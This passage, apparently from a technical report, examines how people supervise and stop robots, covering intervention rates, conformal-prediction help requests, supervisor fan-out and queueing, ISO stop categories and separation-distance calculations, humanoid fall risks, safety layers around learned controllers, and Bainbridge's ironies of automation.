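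The table converts these figures to events per hour. The conversions are rough, and the events are not all of one kind.

| Robot and task | Events per hour | Who counted | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon stowing robot, Hudson and colleagues | About 10 drops or damaged items | Amazon, with human observers | None reported |
| Humanoid in logistics, *Habilis-β* | About 26 interventions | Tommoro, the maker | None reported |
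| Motor soldering, Kim and colleagues | About 0.4 repairs, plus 4 to 5 visits for loading | Neuromeka, the maker | None reported |
| Figure 02 at BMW, Figure AI | Not published; the goal was zero per shift | Figure AI, the maker | BMW confirms the output only |
| Kuavo humanoids, City News Service | At most about 1.2 failures per robot | Not stated | None reported |
| AgiBot humanoids, 24 Chasa | At most about 0.3 failures for the group | Not stated | None reported |

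The makers chose both the tasks and the definitions, so the table is not a sound basis for ranking robots. It does show that a robot that hardly ever fails, like the one on the motor line, can still need people several times an hour.

The published material on mobile robots is more about aims. Coco Robotics, which runs ground delivery robots in cities, wants each operator to manage several robots at once. *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, investor research from Sacra, argues that the bottleneck is how much paid human attention each trip still needs. Operators step in for unusual cases, and the company reassigns them to other robots, even in other countries, when they would otherwise be idle. This describes how the company would like to use its operators' time, but an investor would still need to know the number of interventions per trip.

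### Factories without staff on the floor

A "lights-out" or "dark" factory runs for hours or days with nobody on the production floor. None of the counts in the table comes from one, but the motor line suggests what running one would require. Over the run, the worker would have come by more than 20 times to load and unload and only twice to repair something. To run the line with nobody on the floor, the company would first have to automate the loading, and Kim and colleagues mention that an automatic cable feeder could be added.

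The two loose cables would be harder to deal with. The robot had registered both as properly inserted, and the worker found them during a routine quality check. Without that worker, the faulty motors would have continued down the line, and later tests might not have caught them. Many factories use a machine for this check, but that machine then has to detect failures that the robot missed.

A factory with no staff on the floor may still depend on people who sit in a control room, work for a supplier's remote service, or come in at the end of the shift to clear whatever has piled up. Any measure of human intervention should therefore include remote sessions and the clean-up after the shift.

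### How a robot decides to call a person

The simplest trigger for human intervention is a fixed limit. If a cycle takes too long or a motor pushes too hard, the program stops and raises an alarm. Many robots try again before raising the alarm. On the motor line, a sensor under the work measures the force during insertion, and if the cable jams, the robot pulls it back by 2.5 to 4 millimetres and tries again. Such retries avoid many calls for help, but only when the sensor can detect the problem.

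A confidence threshold is more flexible. The robot's software gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1, and if the best score is below a threshold such as 0.8, the robot waits and calls a person. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* describes Ask Before You Act, a version of this approach by Karli and colleagues. A vision-language-action model produces its output in small units called tokens, and the method uses the model's uncertainty about these tokens to decide when to ask for a correction.

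A confidence score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that the action is right 80% of the time. Neural networks can give wrong actions high scores, and a threshold that works well for one model may produce constant calls for human help with another, or hardly any. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* warns that results depend heavily on the calibration and the threshold, and recommends reporting both alongside any intervention rate.

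Conformal prediction replaces the guessed threshold with one worked out from past cases. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced it for robots whose plans come from a large language model. The method treats each decision as a multiple-choice question and works as follows:

1. Engineers collect N past situations in which they know the right option.
2. For each situation they compute sᵢ = 1 − f(yᵢ), where f(yᵢ) is the model's confidence in the right option yᵢ. A high sᵢ means that the model gave the right answer little credit.
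3. They choose an acceptable error rate ε, put the scores in order, and take the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, counting from the smallest. Call it q.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option y with f(y) ≥ 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With 99 past cases and an ε of 10%, the position is 90. If the 90th score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option in which its confidence is at least 0.3. For example, it might assign 0.55 to "take the grey bracket", 0.35 to "take the black bracket" and 0.10 to "leave both". The first two options meet the threshold, so the robot asks for help. If the confidences had been 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, it would have gone ahead because only the first option met the threshold.

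This procedure guarantees that the options kept will include the right one at least 90% of the time. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the method to teams of robots. Each robot works out its own set of options and can ask another robot or a user for help when it is unsure, so users can see which robot needs help and when.

The 90% guarantee holds only if the right option is on the list and new situations resemble past ones, and a new product or a dirty camera can quickly change that resemblance. The guarantee is also an average over all situations, including those in which the robot asks. Suppose a robot faces 1,000 decisions, asks about 500 of them and goes wrong in 100. If all 100 errors are among the 500 decisions it made alone, one in five of its unsupervised actions is wrong, and the guarantee still holds.

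### Does a robot know when it needs help?

Remote supervision by crew chiefs who wait for calls depends on the robot noticing when it has failed. The Amazon data allow a partial test of this. In 9,311 attempts the robot noticed that the item wouldn't go in and kept hold of it, and in 3,767 something fell on the floor. Hudson and colleagues explain that drops generally have similar causes to the failures the robot detects, except that the robot doesn't detect the lack of space or the bad insertion and carries on. Thin and soft items were the worst, because the robot senses so little resistance from them.

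The robot caught roughly seven in ten of these failures in time. Item tracking recorded the drops only afterwards, which helped in sending someone to pick the items up but was too late to prevent the fall. The detection rate is decent for a machine that handles goods this quickly, but the robot is still far from reliably detecting when it needs help.

The result on the motor line was worse, though the sample was tiny. The robot failed twice and missed both failures, because the software that checks whether a cable is fully inserted reported success too early. Earlier in development, the same kind of software had failed to recognise complete insertions, so the team recorded extra demonstrations of them. The paper doesn't establish that this correction caused the later misses. But any such detector has to trade needless calls for help against undetected failures, and a company that wants fewer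 calls will be tempted to accept more undetected failures.

Whether a robot calls for help depends partly on what it can sense and partly on what its owner is willing to pay for. Sometimes it detects trouble and carries on anyway. Elastic bands hold the goods in Amazon's shelves, and in 4.8% of stows the robot didn't move them fully out of the way. The software continued even when it detected a band in the path, because 60% of such attempts still succeeded and each took only 1 to 4 seconds. That may well have been sensible for a pilot, but these attempts led to a fifth of all the drops, and the team writes that the behaviour has to change as the system grows.

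The claim is therefore true for failures that engineers foresaw and gave the robot a way to detect. For other failures, the number of calls measures how often the robot detected a problem, so a low number may mean that the robot rarely fails or that it often misses its failures. To tell which, somebody has to inspect a sample of the work that the robot reported as successful. Amazon's observers and the motor-line worker did this.

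### Learning from corrections

Each intervention can also be used to train the robot. The basic method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets a partly trained controller run, records what an expert would have done in the situations it reaches, adds these examples to the training data and retrains the controller. A robot trained only on perfect demonstrations has no examples of how to recover from errors. Kim and colleagues needed only 5 corrective recordings for inserting cables, totalling 16 seconds, and 14 for soldering, totalling 38 seconds.

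In HG-DAgger, where HG stands for "human-gated", a person watches the robot and decides when to take over and when to hand back control. The quality of the training data therefore depends on the supervisor paying attention the whole time. In some later methods, including EnsembleDAgger, LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, the robot decides when to ask for help. LazyDAgger is designed to reduce how often control switches between the robot and the person. ThriftyDAgger keeps human help within a set limit and has the robot ask for it when a situation is new or risky.

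*Fleet-DAgger* (2022) extended human supervision from one robot to a fleet that shares a few supervisors. Software ranks the robots by how urgently each needs help and sends the supervisors to those at the top. Their corrections help train a controller that the whole fleet uses, so a person who untangles one robot's cable may spare the others the same problem. Companies benefit because the supervisors they pay to rescue robots also produce training data.

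All these methods assume that the person's correction is better than what the robot was about to do. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested this with eight people who knew how to steer robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks and intervened when it seemed to be failing or making no progress. The researchers compared each human action with the robot's own, using a reference estimate of how well each would turn out in the long run. Depending on the participant, the human action was better in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections.

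At the lower end, that is hardly better than a coin toss. The test was a simulation with eight people, and a supervisor who sees a real arm about to crush a box may do much better. People also stepped in at awkward moments, when a good next move is hardest to find. Still, *Q-OIL* sensibly treats corrections as hints that the robot may depart from. A company that copies every correction into its training data will teach the robot some of its supervisors' mistakes.

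### How many robots can one person supervise?

Olsen and Goodrich proposed a simple estimate in 2003, which they called fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives it as the sum of neglect time and interaction time, divided by interaction time, which is the same as:

robots per supervisor = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to help it each time. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, is NT/IT + 1. If a robot needs 20 seconds of help every 30 minutes (1,800 seconds), the fan-out is 1,800/20 + 1 = 91. If it needs the same help every 5 hours, the fan-out is 18,000/20 + 1 = 901, and each robot gets a person's attention for 20 of every 18,020 seconds, or about 0.1% of the time.

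Measured fan-outs are far smaller. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) arrived at 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight in a simulated search task. For drones on inspection flights, *FleetScape* (2026) measured a call every 263 seconds per drone. About half of these calls were take-offs, which needed 5 seconds of attention, and the rest took 38 to 51 seconds each. That works out at between 9 and 12 drones per pilot. The robots in these studies went at most a few minutes without needing help, so the results don't refute the figure of 91, but they do suggest that nobody should assume it before measuring both times.

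*Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured human intervention for a single robot arm learning four tasks. In the task with a mouse, for instance, the robot ran for 1,909 seconds and needed 45 seconds of help. The paper estimates that ten such robots would take up 8.5 to 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. It notes that these averages don't establish a maximum for how many robots might need help at once or how long they might wait for it.

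That is the main weakness of the fan-out formula. It assumes that the robots take turns, so that each one calls just as the supervisor finishes with the last. Real calls come in clumps. If calls arrive at random and their lengths vary at random too, queueing theory gives the chance that k out of N robots are standing still at a given moment:

P(k) ∝ N!/(N − k)! · (IT/NT)ᵏ

With 91 robots, a neglect time of 30 minutes and an average interaction of 20 seconds, the supervisor is busy 93% of the time. On average, between seven and eight robots are stopped at any moment, and a stopped robot waits nearly two and a half minutes for help. With 46 robots, the average wait drops to about 18 seconds, and the supervisor is busy half the time. With 901 robots that each need help every five hours, about 24 are stopped at any moment, and the average wait is close to eight minutes. To keep waits short, a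 company has to stay well below the fan-out. How far below depends on whether a stopped robot only delays a parcel or blocks a corridor.

Even this is optimistic, because it treats the calls as independent. The instructor at the Dongfeng plant told People's Daily Online that changes in lighting, humidity or the surroundings can affect how the humanoids perform. Such a change, or a faulty software update, could well affect every robot in the hall at once.

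Interaction time is also easy to underestimate. The supervisor has to notice the call, open the right camera view and work out what has happened before helping. On a farm, the supervisor may also have to travel to the robot, a problem that *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (2022) studies with simulated weeding robots. If a robot needs 20 seconds of help every five hours, a ten-minute trip reduces its fan-out from 901 to 30.

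Robots can also perform worse when they share an operator. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) had one operator guide four robots that were reaching for objects in clutter. For 20 scenes, this cut the operator's time from as much as 100 minutes to 25. But planning took slightly longer, fewer attempts succeeded, and the robots waited about 15 seconds on average for the operator's input.

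### Fewer calls, harder cases

Engineers tend to fix a robot's frequent, simple problems first, because those cost the most and are the easiest to reproduce. The bin-picking system, for example, learned to clear its own deadlocks. The remaining calls for human help are more likely to involve something nobody planned for, such as a leaking package or a part from the wrong supplier. These problems take longer to understand, so interaction time rises along with neglect time.

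Longer calls can undo much of the gain from rarer ones. If calls come every 5 hours instead of every 30 minutes, but take an average of 5 minutes instead of 20 seconds, the fan-out falls from 91 (1,800/20 + 1) to 61 (18,000/300 + 1), so one person can look after fewer robots than before. Companies can reduce the time operators spend on each robot with clearer screens, robots that suggest a solution, or one command that goes out to many machines. How much this helps with rare cases is uncertain, since an interface designed for common problems may not show what matters in an unusual one.

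Owners can also use more reliable robots to reduce the number of calls each supervisor gets, but wage costs push them to give each supervisor more robots instead. A supervisor with 901 of these robots would still get a call about every 20 seconds, as often as a colleague with 91 less reliable ones. But each robot that called would have last needed help about five hours earlier, quite possibly from someone else. The supervisor would have to judge a difficult case on a machine whose recent history they don't know, while other robots wait.

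## Can a person stop a robot in time?

Engineers treat stopping a robot to protect someone as a separate job from freeing one that has jammed. A person in the path of a moving arm may have less than a second before it hits them, whereas a supervisor can take a few minutes to attend to a jammed robot.

### Emergency stops and protective stops

A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, usually with a red button, to avert or reduce danger. The machine triggers a protective stop by itself when a sensor or guard detects danger. The sensor may be a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening), a laser scanner that sweeps the floor, or a switch on a gate. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot cell to have both kinds of stop, independent of each other. Both must halt the robot and the cell's other hazardous functions, such as a saw or press next to the arm.

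The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, also requires a normal stop for occasions such as the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, this stop should halt the robot without unintentionally releasing its load. It should also reduce misuse of the emergency stop, which can easily become a habit when the emergency button is the nearest way to halt a machine.

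Stops also differ in what happens to the power. An electrical safety standard, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once. *Glossaries*, from a robot manual, explains that each joint may then brake as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the robot brakes under control along its path, and cuts the power afterwards.
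- Category 2 also brakes under control, but leaves the power on while the robot stands still.

An emergency stop must end with the power off, so it has to be category 0 or 1. For example, Techman Robot's *Safety Manual* specifies a category 1 stop for the emergency button and a category 0 stop for certain faults in the button's circuit. The user must check that no danger remains before releasing the button by hand.

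A Category 2 stop suits places where people come and go all day. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the US agency for workplace safety, the robot can resume work faster after such a stop, and its electrical contacts wear less. It may restart by itself once sensors confirm that nobody is in the guarded space. Until then, a person in that space is standing next to an arm with live motors and depends on electronics to detect any movement and trigger a harder stop.

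### How often a safety function may fail

Every stop depends on sensors, wiring and software that can break. ISO 13849-1, a general standard for machine controls, grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously, from performance level (PL) a, the weakest, to PL e. A dangerous failure is one that can stop the function from protecting people, such as a fault that prevents a scanner from reporting a person's leg. PL b permits fewer than 10 such failures per million hours, PL c fewer than 3 and PL d fewer than 1. Another standard uses a similar scale, called safety integrity levels (SIL).

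*The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation company KEBA, gives a more exact figure for one way of meeting the new requirements, which is SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. At that limit, a safety function would fail dangerously about once in 2.3 million hours, or 258 years, of continuous running. A company running 1,000 such functions continuously could have nearly four dangerous failures a year. Each would injure someone only if a person needed the protection before anyone found the fault, which is a good reason to test safety functions regularly.

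Earlier editions of ISO 10218 required performance level (PL) d for all safety functions. The new edition lists almost every conceivable safety function and gives each a default level, as IBF Solutions explains. The default is PL d for the protective stop and the 250 mm/s speed limit, but only PL c for the emergency stop. The standard therefore allows the emergency stop button to fail more often than the automatic stop. Designers may depart from these defaults if they carry out and document a fuller risk assessment. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard are a separate class, usually with PL b.

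The standard also sets requirements for how robots stop. Part 1, which covers the robot, has separate clauses on limiting stopping time and stopping distance, and a compulsory annex on how to measure them (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers the finished installation and includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a space with people. Only a whole application, including the workpiece and the task program, can be safe to share a space with, since even a gentle arm is dangerous if it carries a knife. ISO (2025) therefore avoids the term "collaborative robot" in part 2.

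Both parts have been harmonised standards in the EU since 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows them can presume that the robot meets the legal safety requirements they cover.

### How much distance a stop needs

A robot that must not touch anyone while it moves has to start braking early enough. Engineers call this method speed and separation monitoring. The protective separation distance is the shortest permissible distance between any hazardous moving part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

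S_p(t₀) = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here t₀ is the moment of calculation, and the terms are:

- S_h: how far the person moves before the robot has stopped
- S_r: how far the robot moves during its reaction time, before it starts to brake
- S_s: how far the robot moves while braking
- C: how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it
- Z_d: the uncertainty in the measured position of the person
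- Z_r: the uncertainty in the position of the robot

If the person and the robot approach each other at constant speeds until braking starts, the formula becomes:

S_p = v_h · (T_r + T_s) + v_r · T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

In this version, v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, T_r is the reaction time and T_s is the time the robot takes to brake. If nothing measures the person's speed, engineers assume a brisk walk of 1.6 m/s. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) uses 2.0 m/s at distances below half a metre, because a person can reach out faster than they can walk.

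Suppose an arm moves at 1 m/s and needs 0.5 seconds and 0.25 metres to brake. The table compares a sensor that triggers the stop after 0.1 seconds with a person who needs one second longer to notice the danger and press a button. It leaves out C, Z_d and Z_r, which would add to both distances.

| | Sensor | Person with a button |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time T_r | 0.1 s | 1.1 s |
| Person's movement, 1.6 · (T_r + 0.5) | 0.96 m | 2.56 m |
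| Robot's movement before braking, 1 · T_r | 0.10 m | 1.10 m |
| Braking distance | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Separation distance | 1.31 m | 3.91 m |

Each further second of hesitation adds 2.6 metres to the distance needed, because the person and the arm both keep moving. One second is already optimistic for someone whose hand isn't near the button, and it assumes the person is paying attention. A company that relied on the button alone would have to keep everyone about four metres from the arm, so nobody could load parts or work beside it.

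Fast protection therefore has to be automatic, and the hand-operated stop supplements it. *Robot stopping functions*, from a robot manual, calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure" and rules it out as a substitute for safeguards or safety functions. The button is still worth having because a person can react to smoke, a strange noise or a slipping load, which a floor scanner can't detect, and can limit the harm after an accident has begun.

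People can protect themselves much better by stopping a robot manually when it moves slowly and stops by default. A person programming an arm from inside the fence holds an enabling device, which is a three-position switch. The robot can move only while the switch is held in the middle position, so it stops if a startled person lets go or clenches their hand. OSHA describes using this device with a speed limit of 250 mm/s, at which the arm travels 25 centimetres in a second instead of a metre.

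### Working closer to the robot

Separation distances of more than a metre take up a lot of factory floor, so engineers try to shorten them, most commonly by dividing the floor into zones. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a set-up in which the robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down when they enter the yellow zone and stops when they enter the red one. If the arm in the example slows to 0.5 m/s and brakes as hard as before, it stops in 0.25 seconds, after moving about 6 centimetres. The separation distance then falls from 1.31 to 0.67 metres.

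A robot can work very close to a person only if it reacts very quickly. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation distance of 0.236 metres for the UR10e, a common light arm, assuming a speed of 5 m/s, a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, a stopping time of 100 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 50 millimetres. The calculation leaves out the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about where the person is. The speed, stopping time and stopping distance also don't fit a single stop well. An arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 100 milliseconds travels 250 millimetres. To stop within 50 millimetres in the same time, it could move at only about 1 m/s.

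Instead of using fixed zones, some systems continuously calculate everywhere the robot and the person could reach before the robot comes to rest, and stop the robot if those areas might overlap. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that this lets a robot continue working with a person about 0.2 metres away, if sensors measure the person's pose without interruption. That is difficult in a workshop where pillars and carried boxes can block the sensors' view.

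The alternative is to allow contact and make it harmless. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below the limits ISO sets for each part of the body. The limits differ for a hand that the robot pushes aside and one that it clamps against a table. OSHA's manual adds that designers should prevent contact with sensitive areas such as the face and throat.

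Svarny and colleagues combined the two methods on a KUKA arm in a mock collaborative task where a person periodically entered the robot's workspace to replace an object. Their best arrangement ran the arm at up to 1 m/s when the person was far away, slowed it to 0.42 m/s when any part of the body came near, and stopped it only when the head came too close. This saved time because the person's hands could be near the arm without stopping it. However, the camera system was not safety-rated and covered only the upper body and hips.

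### When stopping is dangerous

The calculation assumes that a robot is harmless once it has stopped. A machine's "safe state" is the condition it must reach when something fails. For a fenced electric arm with brakes, this usually means standing still without power. Even then, someone whose hand is trapped under the arm may be worse off when the brakes lock. Rescuers may need to move the robot without drive power to free a person, and both parts of ISO 10218 have clauses on this.

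Other machines need power to remain safe. OSHA warns that an arm can drop on a worker when a burst or leaking hydraulic line loses pressure. A gripper that holds a sheet of glass by suction will drop it if the pump stops, and a load hanging from a cable keeps swinging after the machine has halted. A surgical tool in tissue is even harder to stop safely. If it goes limp, it may sink, and if it locks, the patient's breathing may move the tissue against it. The safest response may be to hold the tool with very little force until the surgeon withdraws it.

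Gill-Lakhowal (2026) makes the general point in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping a physical action midway can create its own risks. Engineers should therefore approve in advance how a robot will exit each action, then test the robot by withdrawing its permission to continue at random moments and checking that it follows the plan. For a taught path, an engineer can manage this by going through the steps one by one. With a learned controller, the arm might be in almost any position when the stop comes, so random tests can reveal a bad plan but can't cover every case.

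The problem is most obvious with two-legged humanoids, which stay upright because their motors constantly correct their balance. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors, so the robot would fall. A falling robot 1.7 metres tall can hit somebody well beyond the reach of its arms, so the separation distance would have to allow for the fall. A controlled crouch before the power goes off would be better, but it takes time and may be impossible on stairs or after a motor has failed. The robot could instead keep its power on and balance on the spot, but a fault could then make it move again.

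The existing standards don't cover these hazards. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the standard for driverless trucks excludes actively balancing robots, that ISO 10218 omits the risks of robots moving around, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial settings. ISO is therefore preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The definition includes four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels.

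The standard is still being drafted. ISO (2025) listed it as a working draft in June 2025, and by mid-2026 it had reached the next stage, a committee draft, on which national standards bodies comment. A parallel European project began on 9 January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* and gives a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028.

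Even then, the standard will cover only the robot itself, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. ISO plans a separate part 2 on integrating such robots into applications. Until there is a standard, companies that use humanoids must bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls, according to *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*. Keeping people out of falling range seems sensible for now, although it gives up much of the benefit of a robot built to work where people do.

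### Stopping a robot from another room

When a remote supervisor presses a stop button, the signal takes time to reach the robot. *New EU Machinery Regulation*, a paper by the industrial networking equipment maker HMS Networks, describes two safety circuits for mobile robots. The outer circuit carries the supervisor's commands, and its cycle may take up to several hundred milliseconds. A faster circuit on the vehicle detects pedestrians and has to react in real time.

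If a command takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the person with the button in the earlier example needs another 0.78 metres, for a total of about 4.7 metres. If the video also reaches the supervisor 0.3 seconds late, the total rises to about 5.5 metres. Delay also affects automatic stops if the robot sends its sensor data elsewhere for processing. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) counts the time taken to collect the data and process it on a nearby or distant server as part of the system's reaction time.

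A lost signal is worse than a late one, because the robot would carry on. HMS Networks therefore recommends that the system switch to a safe mode on its own when communication becomes unreliable, which usually means shutting down at least in part. Commonly, the robot stops if a regular message does not arrive within a set time. A vehicle travelling at 1.5 m/s with a limit of 0.5 seconds covers 0.75 metres before it starts to brake. A shorter limit would reduce this distance, but brief gaps in the radio link would then halt the vehicle.

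The problem gets worse as fleets grow. HMS Networks warns that with several hundred machines on one network, safety messages may no longer arrive reliably, and that unstable connections can cause significant downtime. The EU's new rules for autonomous mobile machinery require that a supervisor be able to stop it remotely, but a remote stop is much less suited to preventing an imminent collision with a person than to halting a vehicle that has taken a wrong turn.

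### A simple safety layer around a learned controller

Neither a supervisor nor a learned controller can be relied on to prevent every collision, so engineers put a separate safety controller between the learned controller and the motors. When the learned controller sends a movement command, the safety controller uses its own sensors or signals to check a few quantities, such as the arm's speed and position and the distance to the nearest person. If any of these is outside its limit, the safety controller slows or stops the robot, and the learned controller cannot override it.

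This layer can be simple enough for engineers to verify, unlike a large neural network, because it doesn't need to recognise a bag or plan a grasp. An owner can also load a new model without changing the rule that stops the robot when someone comes within 1.3 metres, though the distance has to be recalculated if the new model makes the robot move faster than the old limit allowed. *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), published by EHS Today, argues for keeping safety systems independent of AI navigation and doing a risk assessment for each site.

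Maintaining the separation often slows the robot unnecessarily, because a simple sensor such as a laser scanner can't distinguish a person from a trolley, or a hand from a head. To reduce this delay, Bricher and Müller used neural networks to locate people, and in some versions individual body parts, in depth-camera images. In a task with three screws on an engine block, their best method cut the cycle time by more than 15% compared with a laser scanner. They tested it with one person and one task, and state that it is not a certified or deployable safety system.

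Bricher and Müller's set-up also shows that the separation is not always clear. The robot accepted changes of speed only through safe inputs, so the vision software sent its commands to a safety controller, which passed them on. This makes the transmission more dependable but does not improve the detection of people. The software failed to detect people in certain poses, and no downstream controller could have corrected this without another sensor. The images also took time to process. Bricher and Müller put the resulting separation distance at less than 1.4 metres, which at walking speed allows for a delay of almost 0.9 seconds, only slightly less than a person needs to press a stop button.

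A well-designed safety layer limits the robot's force and how close it can come to a person, but it can't detect every danger that the learned controller creates. Suppose engineers have validated an arm for handling soft bags among people, and it picks up a screwdriver that somebody left in the bin. Its speed and force stay within their limits, but the tip of the screwdriver would put far more pressure on a person than the edge of a bag would. ISO insists on judging the whole application, which is awkward for learned controllers because they may change part of it by choosing what to pick up. A sensor that checks the object in the gripper would help, but it would need to recognise objects, which would make the layer more complex.

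The safety layer also cannot catch a wrong task done at a safe speed, such as packing two bags in one box. A hospital robot can take a tray of medicines to the wrong ward while driving slowly and touching no one. As Gill-Lakhowal notes, a safe action can still be unauthorized. People often have much more time to stop such an error than to stop a collision. A nurse may have several minutes before a patient takes the wrong medicine. She needs to check the label and know what should have been on it, but she can send the tray back without an emergency stop.

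## Can a person who seldom intervenes still intervene well?

The nurse can send back the wrong tray because she handles medicines every day and knows her patients. A supervisor whose robots request help once every few hours gets little practice at the work they do, and may not know what each robot was doing before its request. Psychologists studied this problem, mostly in pilots and industrial plant operators, long before robots chose their own grasps.

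### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered plants where a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong. She argued that automating such a plant can make the person's job harder, for the following reasons:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of jobs that nobody has thought about supporting.
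2. Most of what remains is watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. By then something is usually wrong with the process, so the operator needs unusual actions and more skill than in normal running.
3. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. After a long time spent only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one.
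4. Knowledge fades too. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching without practice doesn't replace this.
5. Good decisions depend on knowing the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who must act quickly after an alarm can't do that.

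An operator who seldom intervenes gets the hardest cases, with less practice and less knowledge of the situation than someone who had been running the process by hand. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

People find it hard to stay vigilant, that is, to keep paying attention when very little happens. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not do this for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, but then somebody must notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

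A computer may also weigh more factors than a person can, and do so faster. The person then can't check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls the monitor's task impossible if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. A supervisor who has to approve a learned controller's grasps is in much the same position, and doesn't even have a written rule to compare the grasps with.

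Her argument applies to some robots more than others. She allows that a system should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. A jammed picking arm can usually wait while someone works out what happened, so the fifth premise matters less for it than for a surgical robot or a humanoid on a staircase. Skill loss is also a bigger problem with robots that seldom need help. Tommoro's humanoid needed help about 26 times an hour, which gives its operators plenty of practice, but a robot that needs help every five hours doesn't.

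The loss of skill may take years to show. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on skills that their operators had gained from manual work and that later generations could not be expected to have. A warehouse that automates packing will probably choose its first supervisors from people who used to pack by hand and can see at a glance that a bag is lying wrong. Their replacements may never have packed a box, so a company that judges its supervision by the first few years will be too optimistic.

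Later authors have mostly upheld the argument. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies persisted. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software agents. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that engineers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability, although few of their solutions would work without it. Bainbridge had noticed something similar in training, where companies taught operators to follow instructions and then relied on their intelligence in situations the instructions didn't cover.

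### Watching a machine that usually works

Complacency, in this research, means monitoring a system too little because one wrongly assumes it is working properly. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested for it in 40 people over four 30-minute sessions in a simple flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at spotting the malfunctions it missed.

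*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an earlier version with 24 adults in more detail. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The routine corrected either 14 of them (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%), and the participant had ten seconds to catch each of the others. After 40 minutes of practice, the alternating group's detection rate rose above 80%, while the constant group's stayed low. The researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but did not catch up with the alternating group.

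Surprisingly, as long as the routine's performance stayed constant, there was no significant difference in how often people overlooked its failures, whether it caught 87.5% or 56.25% of faults. This is a problem for factories, which want robots to perform consistently.

The word "complacency" is a little unfair to the participants, though. The researchers had told them to concentrate on steering and fuel as well as supervise the routine. In the 1993 experiments, people who only had to monitor the routine detected failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. Poor monitoring was therefore partly due to having other work. Factory supervisors often have other work too, as the worker on the Korean motor line did.

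A related error is automation bias, the tendency to follow what a machine reports or recommends even when other evidence contradicts it. Under EU law, people who oversee high-risk AI systems are expected to be aware of it. People show this bias either by doing nothing because the machine raised no alarm or by acting on a wrong recommendation, for instance when a remote supervisor accepts the grasp that the software has highlighted without looking at the rest of the picture. The worker on the motor line caught the two loose cables because the routine check didn't rely on the software's report.

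### Losing track of the situation

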